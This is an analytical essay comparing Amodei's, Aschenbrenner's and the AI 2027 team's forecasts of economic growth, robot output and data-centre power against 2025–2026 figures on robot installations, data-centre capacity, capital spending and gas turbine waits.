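In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that sustained GDP growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, and he no longer limited this forecast to poor countries. In his 2026 interview with Patel, he expected AI to transform robotics, perhaps a year or two later than other work. That is much more definite than his earlier forecast that people would keep their advantage in the physical world for a "significant time".

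This brings Amodei close to Aschenbrenner on robots, since Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay allowed a few years between superintelligence and robot factories. Amodei gave no date for robots in 2024, so this doesn't show that he has changed his mind about physical limits. But a delay of a year or two would leave robots most of his five-to-ten-year window to spread.

Amodei and the *AI 2027* team also now agree more about the need for restraint. Amodei wrote in 2024 that his forecast was probably near the fastest pace society could absorb without extreme turbulence. In *Plan A*, governments limit growth for much the same reason, but they allow the economy to double up to about once a year. An economy growing at the top of Amodei's range would take nearly four years to double.

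| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2026 | 10–20% | 3.8–7.3 years | 2.6–6.2 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less | 14 or more |
| LessWrong review of *Plan A*, 2026 | 30–60% | 1.5–2.6 years | 14–110 |
| *Plan A*, American economy from 2033 | just over 80% | 14 months | about 360 |

The gap between the forecasts for when robots arrive has therefore narrowed from a possible decade or more to perhaps a few years, but the gap on economic growth remains very large. After ten years at these rates, the economy in *Plan A* would be about 60 times as large as in the most optimistic version of Amodei's forecast, even though *Plan A* is the scenario in which governments hold growth back.

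## Factories, power and output up to late 2026

Current data can show how far robot production would have to rise and can test forecasts for the years before superintelligence. They can't show how quickly factories would multiply afterwards, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Aschenbrenner made the most precise of the earlier forecasts in his table of data centres. *AI 2027* made some about money and computing, but its robot factories don't open until 2028. Counts of robots and gigawatts hardly test Amodei's forecast, which is mainly about biology.

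### How many robots the world makes now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counts industrial robots separately from professional service robots, such as the carts that move goods around warehouses. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots. IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that American factories installed only 38,000 of the industrial robots. The last column of the table assumes that growth continues at its 2025 rate.

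| 2025 | Robots per month | Growth on 2024 | Doublings to reach a million a month | Years to reach a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, world | 50,000 | 11% | 4.3 | 29 |
| Professional service robots, world | 21,000 | 24% | 5.6 | 18 |
| Industrial robots, United States | 3,200 | 11% | 8.3 | 55 |

Even 11% annual growth may be too high for the long run. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). That was more than double the number a decade earlier but 2% below the 2022 record. From that record to 2025, installations grew by an average of only about 3% a year.

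If industrial robot installations kept growing by 11% a year until the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the world would then be installing about 65,000 a month. Installations would have to double every three months to reach a million a month by the end of 2028. However, the scenario counts autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly equipment as robots too, so its starting point is higher. It also gets most of its robots by converting car plants, not by expanding today's robot makers, so slow growth in the existing robot industry is weak evidence against it.

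The same figures give a rough idea of how long robots last. The world's stock of industrial robots rose by 9% to 5 million, an increase of about 410,000. Since factories installed about 600,000, they must have retired roughly 190,000, slightly fewer than they were installing each year just over a decade ago. A robot therefore seems to last somewhat more than a decade, unless the federation assumes a service life when it estimates the stock. If robots made by a superintelligence lasted as long, wear would barely slow their growth. It would slow growth much more for the crude early robots that Kokotajlo imagines, which wear out after a year.

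### Where the robots are, and what they can do

South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with a world average of 152. Bringing the whole world up to South Korea's level would take seven times as many robots, or 23 years of growth at the present 9% a year. South Korea's figure is higher partly because it makes a lot of cars and electronics, which suit robots well. But the gap also suggests that many manufacturers could use more of today's robots and haven't found it worthwhile. This supports the expectation of slow adoption, at least while robots need expensive engineering for each new task. A robot that could learn a job by watching someone do it might spread much faster.

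China uses far more industrial robots than the United States. It accounted for 54% of industrial robot installations in 2024, or about 290,000, and its manufacturers have around 2 million robots in use, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Its five-year plan for 2026–30 puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy. The American car industry, which provides the first robot factories in *AI 2027*, installed 13,500 robots in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. If superintelligence arrived in both countries at about the same time, China would start with many more people who know how to install and repair robots. That supports Aschenbrenner's concern that China is better at building, but it doesn't show that China would win an industrial race, because a lead of a few doublings might not last long if the other country had much better AI.

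Robots' abilities matter more than their numbers, but there is less evidence about them. In January 2026 the federation still described human-level dexterity and productivity as requirements for humanoids to fill labour shortages, according to The Robot Report. It added that AI-driven robots are harder to test and validate than conventional ones, and that developers have to design and certify them to international safety standards. This is a trade body's general judgement, not a measurement of performance such as parts fitted per hour. The federation's press photographs show humanoids on car assembly lines, but not how reliably they work.

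*AI 2027* expects superintelligence to learn from large fleets of robots that companies will have built by 2027. Those fleets are growing, but the largest group of service robots shipped in 2025, 117,000 of them, was for transport and logistics. An AI could learn a good deal from these robots about moving around a warehouse but not much about using hands, which is the kind of experience robot factories would need most.

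All of this is consistent with Aschenbrenner's view that robots will need a few more years after AI can do office work. It also fits *AI 2027*, in which the robots arrive only after superintelligence has designed them. The two differ over how fast a superintelligence could help robots catch up, and we can't tell from today's robots which is right.

### The largest data centres

Data centres are a much better test, because Aschenbrenner gave numbers for 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, the largest in September, was at about 946 MW.

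| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in 2024, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 100,000 in September |
| Computing in 2026 | 1 million | 760,000 in May; 1.1 million projected for July |
| Power in 2026 | 1 GW | 1.04 GW in November |
| Computing in 2028 | 10 million | 3.7 million projected for January |
| Power in 2028 | 10 GW | 2.3 GW planned by the middle of the year |

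Aschenbrenner's row for 2026 is very accurate. Epoch's figure covers only the computing equipment, and adding cooling would bring New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives New Carlisle an 80% range of 740 to 1,450 MW. At either end of that range, Aschenbrenner would still have predicted a tenfold increase two years in advance to within a factor of about 1.5.

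The cost also fits his "tens of billions" of dollars. OpenAI's Stargate programme has planned about 7 GW of capacity at an estimated cost of over $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026). That is roughly $57 billion per gigawatt.

The table in *Situational Awareness* forecasts clusters for training a model, whereas Epoch measures whole data centres, which a company may divide among many tasks and customers. When the *AI 2027* team reviewed the evidence in early 2026, it was extremely unsure but guessed that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. So companies have built the sites that *Situational Awareness* predicted, but they may not be using them as it predicted.

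His forecast of a site with 10 million H100-equivalents in 2028 looks less secure. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly faster than he assumed. But Epoch projects slower growth from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months. At that pace, a site would reach 10 million in spring 2029. If the seven-month pace resumed in January 2028, a site would reach 10 million that November, just in time for his forecast. Epoch's projections include only projects where construction has started, so companies could still add something larger.

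The power forecast is further off. At Hyperion, the site Meta is building in Louisiana, the chips should need only about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, less than half what Aschenbrenner assumed. With chips like those, 10 million H100-equivalents would need 4.4 GW instead of 10 GW. But better chips don't fully explain the error. In a note to a table, Situational Awareness predicts that if chips unexpectedly became much more efficient, companies would use the same power and get more computing. The sites planned for 2028 have less power and less computing than Aschenbrenner forecast. Companies may be struggling to get enough power in one place, as he feared, or they may prefer several sites. Stargate's target, for example, is 10 GW in total, but no single site comes close.

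### How quickly companies can build

The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Some were much faster. Colossus 2 went from no working chips in early September 2025 to the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by mid-October. Hyperion is slower. It was in Epoch's data by December 2024, but Epoch didn't expect it to have any computing power until after December 2026.

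These projects are evidence about the first stage of an industrial explosion, when existing industry switches to a new product. Computing at the largest site has been growing tenfold in about 23 months, and American war production took 18 to 27 months to grow that much. So a few well-funded companies have managed something like wartime growth in one product, without a war or superintelligence. The world's output of industrial robots would have to grow more than twice as fast as that to reach a million a month within a year of superintelligence.

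However, part of the growth in computing comes from better chips, which don't require more concrete or steel. Spending is a better guide to how much companies are building. Quartz reports that the four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, 84% more than in 2024. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take almost four years. Data centres also can't make more data centres, so companies have to buy the chips, transformers and generators from existing factories, and growth has to slow once those factories have no spare capacity. The ten-month doubling in Epoch's projections might be an early sign of that slowdown, or the projections might just be missing projects that nobody has announced yet.

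Spending has nevertheless risen at least as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. He forecast about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Projections in May put the same four companies' 2026 spending at $600–700 billion, and Tom's Hardware later put their plans at about $725 billion (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of that is for AI, but other companies are also investing, and Epoch AI says AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion.

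The projections in Aschenbrenner's later rows are much harder to meet. If investment doubled every year from $500 billion in 2026, it would total $15.5 trillion by the end of 2030. Quartz cites a McKinsey estimate that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centres by then. That estimate now looks low, because five years at $1 trillion would nearly reach it. But Aschenbrenner's total requires annual investment to double three more times after it reaches $1 trillion, and each doubling is harder to finance than the last.

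### Waiting for turbines

Aschenbrenner predicted that electricity would hold back data centres more than chips would, and that companies would turn to natural gas. Dubach, reviewing evidence up to May 2026, finds that both predictions have held up well. Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion. Microsoft joined Chevron and an investment firm to plan 5 GW in West Texas, and Williams committed $5 billion to turbines that supply data centres directly instead of through the grid. Developers planned over 250 GW of new gas capacity in the United States, two and a half times what Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would use.

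Planned plants still need turbines, and Aschenbrenner was too optimistic in thinking that a combined-cycle gas plant would take about two years to build. Dubach reports that the wait for the largest turbines has reached six years, and that manufacturers have sold everything they can make through 2027. A company that ordered one of those turbines in late 2026 might not receive it until 2032, two years after the date in Aschenbrenner's table. He may have identified the right bottleneck but underestimated how long it would last, although the company could use smaller generators or another source of power.

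Adding up announced sizes would also greatly overestimate how much power data centres will have in two years. Dubach gives the planned size of Hyperion as 7.5 GW, while Epoch expects about 1.6 GW of computing equipment there in 2028, though the rest may come later.

Demand from the grid has grown more slowly. Dubach cites an S&P Global figure of 22% growth in data centres' use of grid power in 2025. At that rate, it would double in three and a half years. Aschenbrenner expected AI's share of American electricity production to rise from 1–2% in 2024 to 5% in 2026. The two figures could be consistent, because many data centres do other work. If AI accounted for a fifth of their electricity use and doubled in a year while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%. The 22% also excludes power from gas plants that bypass the grid.

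Companies are getting around the grid but facing new delays, which fits Amodei's general picture fairly well. They are relying mostly on money, while he expects intelligence to help too. A better design might need fewer turbines, but it wouldn't make those already sold to other buyers available any sooner.

The queue for turbines would also affect robot factories. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, turbine makers would already have years of orders, many of them for data centres. The first robot factories in *AI 2027* are converted car plants that already have electricity, so the queue might not delay the first million robots a month very much. It would be a much bigger problem for later expansion, unless the AI could build turbine factories quickly or rely on solar panels.

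### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated how fast the world had moved on each measure relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value around October. Growth predicted to take two months took about six, so by this simple calculation OpenAI's valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

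Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), but this figure combines widely differing results.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | rapid growth | rapid growth | mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
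| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | behind |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | well behind |
| How much AI speeds up research on AI software | large gains during 2025 | about the level first estimated for early 2025 | well behind |

Computing capacity is the only physical measure here, and it did better than most of the software measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing. When the team gave every prediction equal weight, the average pace rose to 75% and the median to 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because it was mainly unsure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing, rather than how much computing there would be.

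The poor score for AI research mostly reflects a revised starting point rather than unexpectedly slow improvement, according to a reply by one of the graders on Second Thoughts. The team had lowered its estimate of how useful AI already was at the beginning of 2025, which made the later level look worse against the original forecast. The financial score of 80% averages revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, and valuation, which was behind it.

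The team later raised its overall estimate to roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, after dropping some of the older predictions. Revenue has moved further ahead of the forecast. In AI 2027, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in August, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about two-thirds of the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner thought a big technology company might reach by the middle of the year.

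The grades are good evidence that the team understood the AI business and chip supply. They are not direct evidence about robots, because none of the graded predictions concerned robots or factories. Someone could accept every grade and still expect the gap between superintelligence and a million robots a month to be three months or ten years rather than one year.

### More activity than output

Even where people use AI heavily, finished output has risen much less than the speed of individual tasks. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much AI sped up their coding, and the median answer was a factor of two. The *AI 2027* team thinks this means AI software research as a whole has sped up by much less than that, because researchers still wait for computing power to run their experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it twice as fast, the whole job would go only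 a third faster.

People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks where they could use AI tools from early 2025. The result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, but it is a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. This is close to what the economists' weak-link models predict. With an elasticity of 0.5, making coding 2.8 times as productive would raise releases by 30% if coding accounted for a little over a third of the work. The rest includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people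 to use it. The result favours Amodei's view that other inputs limit what extra intelligence can achieve, at least for present systems. It doesn't show what would happen if AI could also do the testing and deciding, as all three forecasts assume it will.

National output is harder still to interpret, because building data centres adds to GDP before the AI inside them is useful. If the four companies raise their spending from $413 billion to $725 billion in 2026, the increase would equal about 1% of American GDP. The effect on growth would be smaller, because some of the money goes to imported chips and sites abroad, which add nothing to American output. Still, the spending could noticeably raise growth even if AI had made no worker more productive.

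Aschenbrenner's table implies a much larger effect later in the decade. Investment would rise from about $4 trillion in 2029 to $8 trillion in 2030, an increase equal to about 12% of American GDP, though spread across the world. If that happened, very fast growth in 2030 could come mostly from building data centres, and economists would have to look at what the data centres produced to find out whether AI had transformed the rest of the economy.
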